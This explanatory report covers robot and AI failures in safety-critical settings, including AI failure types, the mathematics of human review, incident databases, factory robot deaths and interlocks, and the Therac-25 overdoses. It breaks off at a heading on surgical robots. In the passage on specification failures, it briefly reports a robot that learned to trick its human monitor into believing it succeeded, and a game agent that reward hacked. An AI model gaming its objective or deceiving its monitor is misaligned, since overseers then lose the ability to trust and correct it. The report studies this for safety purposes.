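# Malfunctions and unintended consequences of robots and AI in critical applications, and how far human oversight limits them

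## What can go wrong, and what a human check can add

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or other serious harm. Aircraft, cars, nuclear reactors and radiation therapy machines have been safety-critical for decades. Robots and artificial intelligence (AI) now do safety-critical work too. They hold surgical instruments, steer cars, pick out targets for air defence crews, read X-ray images for signs of cancer, score citizens for the risk of fraud and change live computer systems. In most of these settings, somebody has the job of catching the machine's mistakes. Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can notice, stop, correct or overrule a machine. Legislators often require it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that research on whether it works has given mixed results, and notes the irony that the overseers are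 often the same experts whose performance the machine was supposed to beat.

Engineers accept some risk in a system they consider safe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Engineers have made this risk very low in commercial aviation. In 2022 the fatality risk on passenger jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

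Engineering standards provide for failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data rather than written rules, falls far short of this. On ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent. The National Academies consider the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone, so something else has to close it, and human oversight is one candidate.

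### Malfunctions and unintended consequences

A malfunction occurs when a system does not do what its makers designed it to do. For example, the obstacle sensor on a garage door burns out, and the door comes down on a bicycle. An unintended consequence occurs when a system works as designed but still causes harm, because its designers did not foresee the situation or its effects. For example, a navigation app finds the fastest way round a traffic jam and sends every driver down the same narrow street, trapping an ambulance.

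Safety engineers use separate standards for malfunctions and unintended consequences. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, covers faults. Engineers work out what can break and design the system so that the failure does no harm. ISO 21448, a newer standard for road vehicles, covers systems that operate as intended but face situations they can't handle or are misused in foreseeable ways.

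Well-tried defences against faults include redundancy, interlocks and safe states. Redundancy is a second, independent means of doing the same job if the first fails. An interlock is a device that physically or electrically blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions hold, such as the one that prevents a microwave oven from running with its door open. A safe state is a condition, such as standing still, that a system can enter after a fault without causing harm. Unlike a factory robot, an airliner at cruising height has no safe state, so its pilots have limited time to think after a fault.

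These defences do little against a machine that is working as its makers intended. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the lessons of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the first of which is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Its example is software that predicts crime. Even if developers adjust the model's outputs to satisfy any measure of fairness they choose, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there, and those arrests then become training data for the next model. Testing the model alone will not reveal this problem, because it comes from how the police use the model.

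Malfunctions are harder to distinguish from design limits in learned systems. A conventional program malfunctions when it departs from its specification. But nobody specifies the correct output of an image classifier for every possible image, so when the classifier mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, one engineer may call it a malfunction and another a limit of the design. The distinction is still useful because a broken part needs repair, while a system whose designers did not foresee its surroundings needs a new design or a narrower use.

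### How AI systems fail

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts AI failures into failures of robustness, specification and assurance. Arnold and Toner credit this scheme to the safety team at the AI company DeepMind and illustrate it with invented scenarios, most based on real incidents.

Robustness failures happen when a system receives an unfamiliar input. In one scenario, a phone app for spotting skin cancer does well in field tests and millions of Americans install it. A few years later, late-stage diagnoses among Black patients climb sharply because the training and test data came mainly from northern Europe. People cannot trust a learned model on inputs that its training data doesn't cover, and the National Academies explain that coverage is hard even to define for video or radar. Existing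 methods also have difficulty deciding whether a new input is familiar, which does more damage to oversight. The model may return its answer to a strange case in the same form as its answer to an ordinary one, so the person in charge gets no signal to look closer. Attackers can also produce misleading inputs on purpose. In one experiment that Arnold and Toner cite, researchers made computer vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs.

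A specification failure occurs when the designer sets a goal that captures only part of what people want, and the system pursues that part. Arnold and Toner imagine a power company whose software shifts production between plants to earn the most money during a heat wave. The objective leaves out wear on the equipment, so dozens of turbines fail and blackouts follow. An extreme form is reward hacking, in which the system satisfies its objective as written but defeats the purpose. Researchers have watched a boat in a video game learn to set itself on fire to earn points, and a robot learn to trick its human monitor into thinking that it was succeeding at its task. The robot is more worrying for anyone who relies on oversight, because it learned to get around the human check.

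Arnold and Toner call it a failure of assurance when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. Testers cannot try every input on a modern model, and checking a sample of its decisions gives them confidence only about the average case, not the extremes. They also cannot easily work out from the model's internals why it acts as it does. Human overseers may fail too. In another scenario, software successfully spreads New York's emergency calls across the city's hospitals through November and December. On New Year's Day, it begins sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but don't intervene, because the software's odd decisions have always turned out well before.

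Researchers distinguish two lapses of this sort. Automation complacency means watching a machine less closely when it usually works. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The dispatchers were watching, so theirs is a case of bias. Laboratory experiments have produced both. At other times a person wants to intervene but cannot, because the system acts within microseconds or the controls get in the way.

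Many of these problems are older than machine learning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes adaptive controllers from the 1970s and 1980s that could run smoothly for a long time, drift out of tune because the smooth running gave them too little information, and then suddenly oscillate. This baffled operators who did not know about the effect. The paper also draws on Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems with tightly linked parts will inevitably have accidents that their operators cannot comprehend. More instruments do not always help. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which left the operators more confused.

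### What the person does

Writers on oversight often distinguish a human in the loop, who must act or approve before the machine's output takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the machine act by itself and can intervene. These terms are coarse, and it is better to distinguish oversight jobs by what happens if the person does nothing.

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
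|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Commands each movement, which the machine carries out | The machine stays still |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each proposal | Nothing takes effect |
| Watching | Follows the machine's work and steps in when needed | The machine's action stands |
| Fallback | Takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits | Nobody is in control, unless the machine can reach a safe state |
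| Remote advice | Answers a query from a machine somewhere else | The machine waits or proceeds without the answer |
| Second opinion | Judges the same case as the machine, and a rule combines the two judgements | The machine's judgement stands alone, if the rule allows it |

A change of software can turn a person's job from watching into fallback. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must stay engaged and watch. At Level 3, the driver may disengage but must be prepared to intervene on request, as the fallback. A driver who has disengaged knows much less about the road when the request comes.

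Dobbe, drawing on Leveson, lists four things that any controller, human or machine, needs to keep a process safe: a goal that includes the safety limits, the ability to affect the system, the ability to observe its state, and a model of the process. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves. Designers can easily supply some of these and forget the rest. A stop button lets a person act but doesn't show what the machine's sensors are detecting. Full controls and good displays are of little use to someone who doesn't know that a particular automatic function exists.

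### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose that a machine gets a share p of its cases wrong and that a person reviews every case. The person can go wrong in two ways. In a miss, the machine is wrong and the overseer lets the error through. In a false override, the machine is right and the overseer replaces its output with a wrong one. Write m for the share of the machine's errors that the person misses, and f for the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

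p·m + (1 − p)·f

The first term is what remains of the machine's errors. The second is what the person adds.

Some purely illustrative numbers show how much the second term matters. Let the machine err once in a thousand cases (p = 0.001) and let the person miss one error in ten (m = 0.1). If the person never overturns a correct output (f = 0), the error rate falls tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001. Now let the person wrongly overturn two correct outputs in a thousand (f = 0.002). The rate becomes 0.0001 + 0.999 × 0.002, or about 0.0021, which is twice that of the machine alone. In a million cases:

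| Machine | Person | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Catches the error | p·(1 − m) | 900 |
| Wrong | Misses it | p·m | 100 |
| Right | Leaves the output alone | (1 − p)·(1 − f) | 997,002 |
| Right | Overturns it wrongly | (1 − p)·f | 1,998 |

Review lowers the error rate only while f stays below p·(1 − m)/(1 − p), here about 0.0009. This limit is higher for a less accurate machine. With p = 0.1, the same reviewer would cut the error rate from 0.1 to 0.0118. So a check that prevented many errors when the machine was poor can add errors overall as the machine improves, even if the reviewer performs just as well as before.

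All this counts every error alike, which is seldom right in safety work. Stopping a robot arm for nothing may cost a minute's production, and failing to stop it may cost a hand. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI output as a problem in signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, and gives the threshold that makes the best of unequal stakes. The reviewer should step in when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to arise from a wrong output as from a right one, where

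β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)]

V_CR is the value of leaving a correct output alone and V_H that of catching an error; C_FA is the harm from a false override and C_M that from a miss. With p = 0.001, the first bracket is 999, so if the stakes are equal, the reviewer should require overwhelming evidence before overriding an output. If catching an error matters a thousand times as much as sparing a correct output, the threshold drops to about 1, and a small but steady number of false overrides is acceptable.

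By the same theory, the reviewer in the example is already very good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Sensitivity, written d′, measures this ability regardless of how readily the person intervenes. It equals Φ⁻¹(1 − m) − Φ⁻¹(f), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and for m = 0.1 and f = 0.002 it is 4.2. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 could catch 93 percent of errors while overturning 7 percent of correct outputs. To catch 90 percent of errors, this reviewer would have to overturn about 4 percent of correct outputs, and the error rate after review would be more than forty times the machine's own. If missing an error and overturning a correct output are equally harmful, this reviewer does best by intervening so rarely that only about one error in five is caught. The error rate then falls from 0.001 to 0.00086, which hardly justifies the reviewer's time.

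A person's m also depends on how common errors are: the rarer they are, the larger the share that people miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label data, found that miss rates fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common. When 10 percent of the items were targets, individuals in one condition missed more than half of them. Combining several people's judgements did not lower the miss rate in that condition, as expected if each person is more likely than not to miss a target, though it helped in almost every other condition. Those targets were still a hundred times as common as the errors in the worked example. An m measured in a trial where errors are common may therefore be too low for real work, where they are rare. False overrides should also become rarer as errors do, so the combined total could rise or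 fall, but the person is there to prevent misses.

The value of m depends on the machine too. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on pairs of faces that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. Even untrained reviewers could detect false matches, but at the strictest setting, where the software wrongly matches about one pair of different people in 100,000, their detection rate was less than half the rate at looser settings. The strict setting probably leaves only the pairs that look most alike, so the errors it removes are largely ones a person would have caught anyway. Detection also varied between algorithms with comparable error rates, so m can't be inferred from a machine's accuracy figures.

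The formula also overstates the benefit of oversight because it assumes that the person sees every case and replaces each wrong output they reject with a right one. If the machine acts before anyone can respond, m equals 1 and the check adds nothing.

### What the incident catalogues count

A register of past failures would be a natural place to look for real values of p and m. Two large registers cover AI in general, but they use different criteria for what to include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, but reports that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged as of July 2025.

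Human editors compile the AI Incident Database from public reports. It held 92 incidents when Williams and Yampolskiy examined it in 2021. It gained 148 from May to July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). By mid-November its incident ID numbers had reached 1828, which only roughly indicates the total. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) has editors check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. Incident 1825 clearly meets these criteria. On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, with a safety officer on board, swerved to avoid an oncoming large vehicle and hit a stone wall. No one was injured.

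The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), held about 18,100 entries in early October 2026 and about 19,533 by 2 December. That is more than ten times the number in the other catalogue, and the monitor's rules for adding entries explain much of the difference. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI stories into incidents, in which harm occurred; hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm; and unrelated events. A hazard need not involve any failure. Recent ones include a credit rating agency's stress test, which had led to no downgrades, and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be entered as a separate event,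 so a long-running story can count more than once.

Neither catalogue can give a failure rate, because that requires exposure data, meaning the number of hours, miles or procedures over which failures are counted. Aviation's figure of 0.11 is based on a count of flights. Calculating a rate from the crash in Toyooka would require knowing how far such buses drive without crashing, and the US register of medical device reports also lacks exposure data. The records are also a skewed sample. Atherton and McGregor expect too many from wealthy countries, prominent companies and the English-language press, and too few from inside private organisations. They warn against using incident counts as comparative safety rates. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the same database, describes the database's statistics as heavily affected by sampling bias. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and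 hazards reported by the media* therefore analyses shares of media coverage across 14 themes and does not estimate how often systems fail. The rise from 92 incidents to about 1,800 may reflect more AI, worse AI, more reporters or more active editors.

Incident databases seldom record errors that a person caught, which is a worse problem for judging human oversight. The AI Incident Database does accept some rescues. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as near harm, but it usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The database also normally excludes cases where a lawyer finds and deletes an invented citation in a private draft, or where nobody relied on a chatbot's wrong answer. The OECD's hazard category could in principle include a caught error, but only if a newspaper wrote about it, and few newspapers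 report routine corrections such as a clerk fixing a form.

Of the million cases in the worked example, a catalogue might hold some of the 100 misses, very few of the 900 catches and hardly any of the 1,998 false overrides. In a false override the harm comes from the person, so the AI system would probably fail the test of causation. Someone who knew oversight only from such records would see it fail nearly every time. Researchers need both caught and missed errors to estimate m, and they also need correct outputs to estimate f. They can get all of these by planting errors among correct material. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the false ones, because a test that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion. The drawback is that planted errors have to be fairly common to keep the test to a practical length,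 and people find errors more easily when they are common.

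## Factory robots: separating people from the machine

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a five-storey storage rack to fetch a part by hand. One-ton robotic carts with mechanical arms normally did this, but the system was not working properly that day. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a problem with the automated inventory, while the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that the robot was working too slowly. A robotic arm hit Williams in the head and killed him. The machine kept running, and no one found him for half an hour. His family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury later ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay them $10 million.

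The original fault, whatever it was, brought Williams into the rack, where an arm doing its ordinary work killed him. A barrier that stopped the carts when he entered the rack would probably have saved him, but a more reliable arm would not have. Engineers have since based most factory robot safety on keeping people away from a robot whenever it can move.

### Who is killed, and doing what

The US government's Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents, but it has no separate code for robots. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, therefore searched its accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and checked the results by hand. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. Thirty-five of the dead were men, and the largest age group was 35 to 44. Most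 worked in manufacturing for employers with more than 100 staff, and most of the robots were fixed in place. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the victim. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The descriptions specify the task in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of the 17 the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

Layne thinks the search missed some deaths. Federal researchers had earlier identified at least 61 for 1992 to 2015, according to the trade magazine EHS Today, about 50% more than Layne found and over a shorter period. The total evidently depends heavily on what researchers count as a robot. The deaths Layne found were spread evenly over the years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, but nobody can calculate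 it without exposure data.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, and most are minor. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims to a state insurer that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. In 85 percent, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work. One claim led to a death benefit. In 202 claims the robot had no power, and some workers strained their backs lifting equipment or fell. Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but they did not adjust for the number of robots in use, and their data ended in 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic.

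National figures from other countries use different thresholds, so they aren't directly comparable. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* examines 77 severe injuries that US employers reported from 2015 to 2022. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019.

### Why maintenance is dangerous

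On 21 September 2026, two men entered the work area of a robot that stacks goods on pallets at an Ottogi SF plant in Goseong, South Korea, to check a fault. One came out, thought the other had too, and pressed the reset button. The robot started up and crushed the second man between its arm and a pallet, and he died four days later. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) reports this account from a company disclosure. *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026) reports that the labour ministry found nobody had locked or tagged the equipment, which is required during robot repairs, and that the victim's normal job was driving a forklift.

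静岡労働局's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, a list of fatal accidents from the labour bureau in Shizuoka, Japan, includes another victim from outside the regular robot crew. In June 2025, an agency worker leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker, who died the following January. Temporary work agencies also accounted for 114 of the Ohio claims, mostly for people they had placed in factories.

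Workers stay outside the fence during normal production but go inside it for maintenance, when they may misjudge what the robot is about to do. A motionless robot may be off, or it may be waiting partway through its program for a sensor signal. Clearing a jam or wiping the sensor can trigger that signal. Murashov and colleagues note that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings, so the arm moves as it would in an empty cell. In one death that Layne describes, someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim. In another, a moulding machine began its next cycle while a worker was on top of its robot, looking for tools.

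Some faults appear only when the robot moves. In 2018, a 63-year-old American worker adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart three robots so he could check the repair. He watched two full cycles. During the third, he stepped into one robot's area and the robot came down on his head, according to the official record in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*.

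### From fences to force limits

The oldest protection is a fence around everything the arm can reach. Workers still have to get in, so the fence has a gate with an interlock that stops the robot when the gate opens. Closing the gate should not restart the robot; someone has to press a reset button outside the fence, ideally where they can see the whole cell.

Every cell also has emergency stop buttons, which depend on human oversight more than any other device here. Someone has to notice the danger and press a button in time, so engineers treat the buttons as a backup to the other safeguards.

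Cutting the power every time a worker loads a part wastes time, because the robot then has to start up again. A safety-rated monitored stop avoids this by keeping the motors powered while the robot holds still. A separate safety circuit monitors the robot and cuts the power if it moves. When the worker leaves, the robot can resume.

Speed and separation monitoring goes further and lets the robot keep moving while someone is nearby. Scanners or cameras measure the distance to the person, and the robot slows down or stops before the gap becomes too small. In simplified form, the smallest permissible gap is

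S = v_h·(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed, which designers usually take as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The system takes time t_r to react, and the robot then takes time t_s to stop, covering a braking distance B. C is an allowance for measurement errors and for a hand that gets past the sensor before being detected. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the gap must be at least 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2, or about 1.1 metres. If the robot moves at a quarter of that speed and stops in 0.1 seconds, 0.56 metres is enough, which is why such robots slow down as people approach.

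If people and robots have to touch, the remaining option is to limit the force of contact. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people, sets limits for each part of the body. For clamping, the limit is 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the hand, and 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. These limits protect people only if the tool is also harmless. The German Aerospace Center tested a lightweight robot arm on lamb tissue and artificial skin, with tools that included a screwdriver, a knife and a needle. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports deep penetration of soft tissue when collision detection was off. Hands are also a particular problem for sensors. The US study of severe injuries calls for guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect a single limb, and for more effort to prevent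 finger amputations.

### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. The 2025 edition took nearly eight years and was the first major revision since 2011, according to *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), an announcement by A3, the robot industry's US association.

Much of the revision spells out what engineers had previously inferred. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* argues that manufacturers already met many of these requirements, since their robots wouldn't have worked otherwise, but that explicit rules give buyers a common baseline for comparison. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists clearer functional safety requirements and two classes of robot among the main changes. Class I is for small, slow robots that can exert little force, and Class II is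 for all others. The standard includes a test for measuring that force. In Part 2, a mandatory annex now specifies how reliable each safety function must be, and the list of significant hazards has grown from three pages to eight, according to the equipment maker IDEC.

The new edition also incorporates the rules of ISO/TS 15066 for robots that share space with people. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* explains that the standard's working group advises against the word "cobot", short for collaborative robot, because only an application can be collaborative. The same arm may be safe when handing over a sponge but lethal when handing over a blade. The edition adds cybersecurity requirements, which matter for safety because an intruder who can raise a robot's speed limit over the network can undo the protection that limit gave.

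### How often a stop may fail

Safety devices break too, so engineers limit how often this may happen. A dangerous failure, such as a gate switch stuck in the "closed" position, leaves a safety function unable to work when someone needs it. A failure that stops the robot unnecessarily isn't considered dangerous because it only interrupts production. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, sorts safety functions into five performance levels by their average rate of dangerous failures.

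| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of nonstop running per failure, at the highest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 |

Level d has long been the usual requirement for robots. Take a stop function in the middle of that range, which fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. A company with 2,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulates 8 million robot-hours a year, and 8,000,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ gives four dangerous failures. (Aviation's targets for its worst failures are hundreds of times stricter.)

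Each of the four faults can hurt someone only if a person is within reach while the stop isn't working. If people are within reach 1 percent of the time and technicians find each fault immediately, the company can expect one dangerous encounter in 25 years. This estimate depends heavily on finding faults immediately, but a stuck gate switch may give no sign of trouble until the next person opens the gate and walks in, relying on it. Designers therefore fit the gate with two switches on separate circuits and have the controller stop the robot if their signals differ.

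A person would find it very hard to match this. Suppose someone enters each of the 2,000 cells once a day, 250 days a year, and the only protection is a colleague who checks that the cell is empty before restarting the robot. That makes 500,000 checks a year. To restart a robot with someone in the cell no more than four times a year, the colleagues could make only one mistake per 125,000 checks. Even that would be worse than the stop function, because all four mistakes would put a person in danger.

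The interlock works without anyone having to judge whether the robot is behaving correctly, and it works the same way for a tired technician and a new forklift driver. Such hardware can look unnecessary when it rarely has to act, and the makers of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine removed it from their design.

### How people defeat the safeguards

In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, went to check a faulty robot. Opening the safety barrier would have cut the power, but Urada jumped over it. He apparently started the robot by accident, and died when it pinned him against another machine. The interlock had left the power on because it detected only whether the barrier was open.

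The same gap can open even when no one breaks a rule. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 accident in which an American worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door behind him. With the door closed, the interlock could no longer protect him, and the robotic arm struck him and ruptured his intestines. A pressure mat or scanner inside the cell would close this gap if it covered every place where a person can stand or crouch.

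Some workers deliberately bypass interlocks by taping down the switch or keeping a spare key in it. They usually have a reason, such as the time that safe entry takes. If boxes jam twenty times a shift and each proper entry takes several minutes, the entries can take more than an hour in total. In February 2024, a palletizer at a US cheese manufacturer crushed an operator at 3:50 a.m. The employer thought he might have entered the machine to straighten a crooked box, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine*. Making jams rarer, or letting workers clear them from outside the machine, probably does more good than adding another warning sign.

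For repairs, Layne recommends a complete power shutdown with lockout and tagout. Each worker puts a personal padlock and name tag on the main switch and keeps the key, so the power can't come back on until the last person has left and removed their lock. At the Ottogi SF plant, this would have disabled the reset button while the second man was inside. But lockout works only if people do it every time, so safety depends more on human attention during maintenance than during production, when fences and interlocks provide most of the protection.

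A technician who has to see the robot move cannot lock out its power. Instead, the robot runs at no more than 0.25 metres per second while the technician holds an enabling switch halfway down. The switch is designed to stop the robot if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

All these stops depend on a robot staying where it is when it loses power. A fixed arm does, because brakes clamp its joints when the current fails. Wheeled robots generally do too, but they travel through the whole building and can't be fenced in, so they have to carry their own sensors. Seven of the 41 deaths Layne counted involved mobile robots. In one accident, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed the worker. In Ohio, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety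 switch, and the wheel ran over his hand.

A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. An emergency stop that cuts the power therefore makes it fall, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. If a rigid, uniform body of height L topples about its feet, its top hits the ground at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.7 metres, that is about 7 metres per second, 28 times the speed limit for a robot arm with a technician beside it. A real robot would land somewhat differently because its joints bend, but it may weigh as much as an adult.

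The robot could instead kneel or sit before the power goes off. This takes a few seconds, and its sensors, software and motors must all keep working during that time, even though a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. An ordinary emergency stop is reliable because it doesn't depend on any of them. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to keep their balance. Part 2 of ISO 10218 doesn't cover places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so it doesn't apply to a humanoid in a shop. In a factory, a fence still works if it stands further away than the robot can fall.

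## Medical machines under a clinician's control: Therac-25, surgical robots and AI navigation

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons or, for deeper tumours, X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven of the machines in the US and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The estimated doses for four of the six patients range from 13,000 to 25,000 rads.

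### The bug and the missing interlock

To make X-rays, the Therac-25 fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one it used for electron treatment. A target turned the electrons into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam and greatly weakened it. For electron treatment, magnets spread the weaker electron beam over the treatment area. A turntable rotated the equipment for each type of treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the electron position, there was no target or filter to weaken it.

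In the earlier Therac-20, protective circuits independent of the computer kept the beam off in such a case. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, with no justification for the figure.

The software contained a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on the timing of processes that run at the same time. An operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electron. By then, one part of the program had already accepted the "x" and begun setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout, but a programming mistake switched the check off after the first of several short delays, so it could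 miss a correction completed within the eight seconds. Another part of the program did detect the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen now showed an electron treatment, but the beam was still set for X-rays, and the program apparently never compared the two.

The Therac-25's fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, corrected an "x" to an "e" and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when she pressed "P" for "proceed" and the machine fired again. She could neither see nor hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later.

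AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then retraced her steps with her and practised until he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will.

After hearing about the bug, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, looked for it in the Therac-20. His machine tended to blow fuses when a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing were setting off the same bug, and the machine's independent protective circuits were keeping the beam from coming on. Leveson and Turner call the error just a nuisance on the Therac-20, but the same faulty code killed two people in Tyler on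 the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits.

### What the operators could know

Therac-25 operators had to approve each restart after a pause by pressing P, which they could do up to five times before the machine required a reset. Pressing P was a reasonable response to what the console showed. The strong beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading and the patient seemed to have received too little radiation. Error messages often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had led her to believe that overdosing a patient was virtually impossible.

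Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eleven machines paused four times a day, 250 days a year. They would have paused about 18,000 times in the roughly 20 months in which the six accidents occurred. Operators who treated every pause as a possible overdose would have been wrong about 3,000 times for each time they were right. The stakes might have justified that caution, but it would not have prevented the first burst of radiation, which was over in less than a second, before the message appeared. Refusing to press P could only have spared patients the repeat bursts. In Hamilton, Ontario, where the display read "no dose", the operator made four more attempts after the first.

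Some people suspected the machine, but AECL reassured them. The first victim, in Marietta, Georgia, said at once that it had burned her, but the technician replied that this was not possible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the beam could come on without spreading, its engineers said it couldn't. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and claimed to have made them at least 100,000 times safer. A physicist in Yakima, Washington, later cited this claim to explain why staff there had not believed that a patient's burns came from an overdose. Canada's radiation regulator wanted dose-rate faults to end the treatment instead of pausing it, but AECL only reduced the number of retries allowed after a pause from five to three.

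In January 1987, a different software fault caused another overdose in Yakima. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that even if AECL's fix worked, there might be other dangerous faults. The FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise clinics to stop routine use. Leveson and Turner describe the hardware that AECL then added, including a circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant had recommended such a sensor after the Hamilton accident, six months before the first overdose in Tyler. Both devices can protect patients even if some software bugs are never found. Thirty years later, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that engineers were still often replacing hardware backups with software, and that it was unrealistic to rely on operators to catch errors, particularly without giving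 them the means to do so.

### Surgical robots and the option of doing without them

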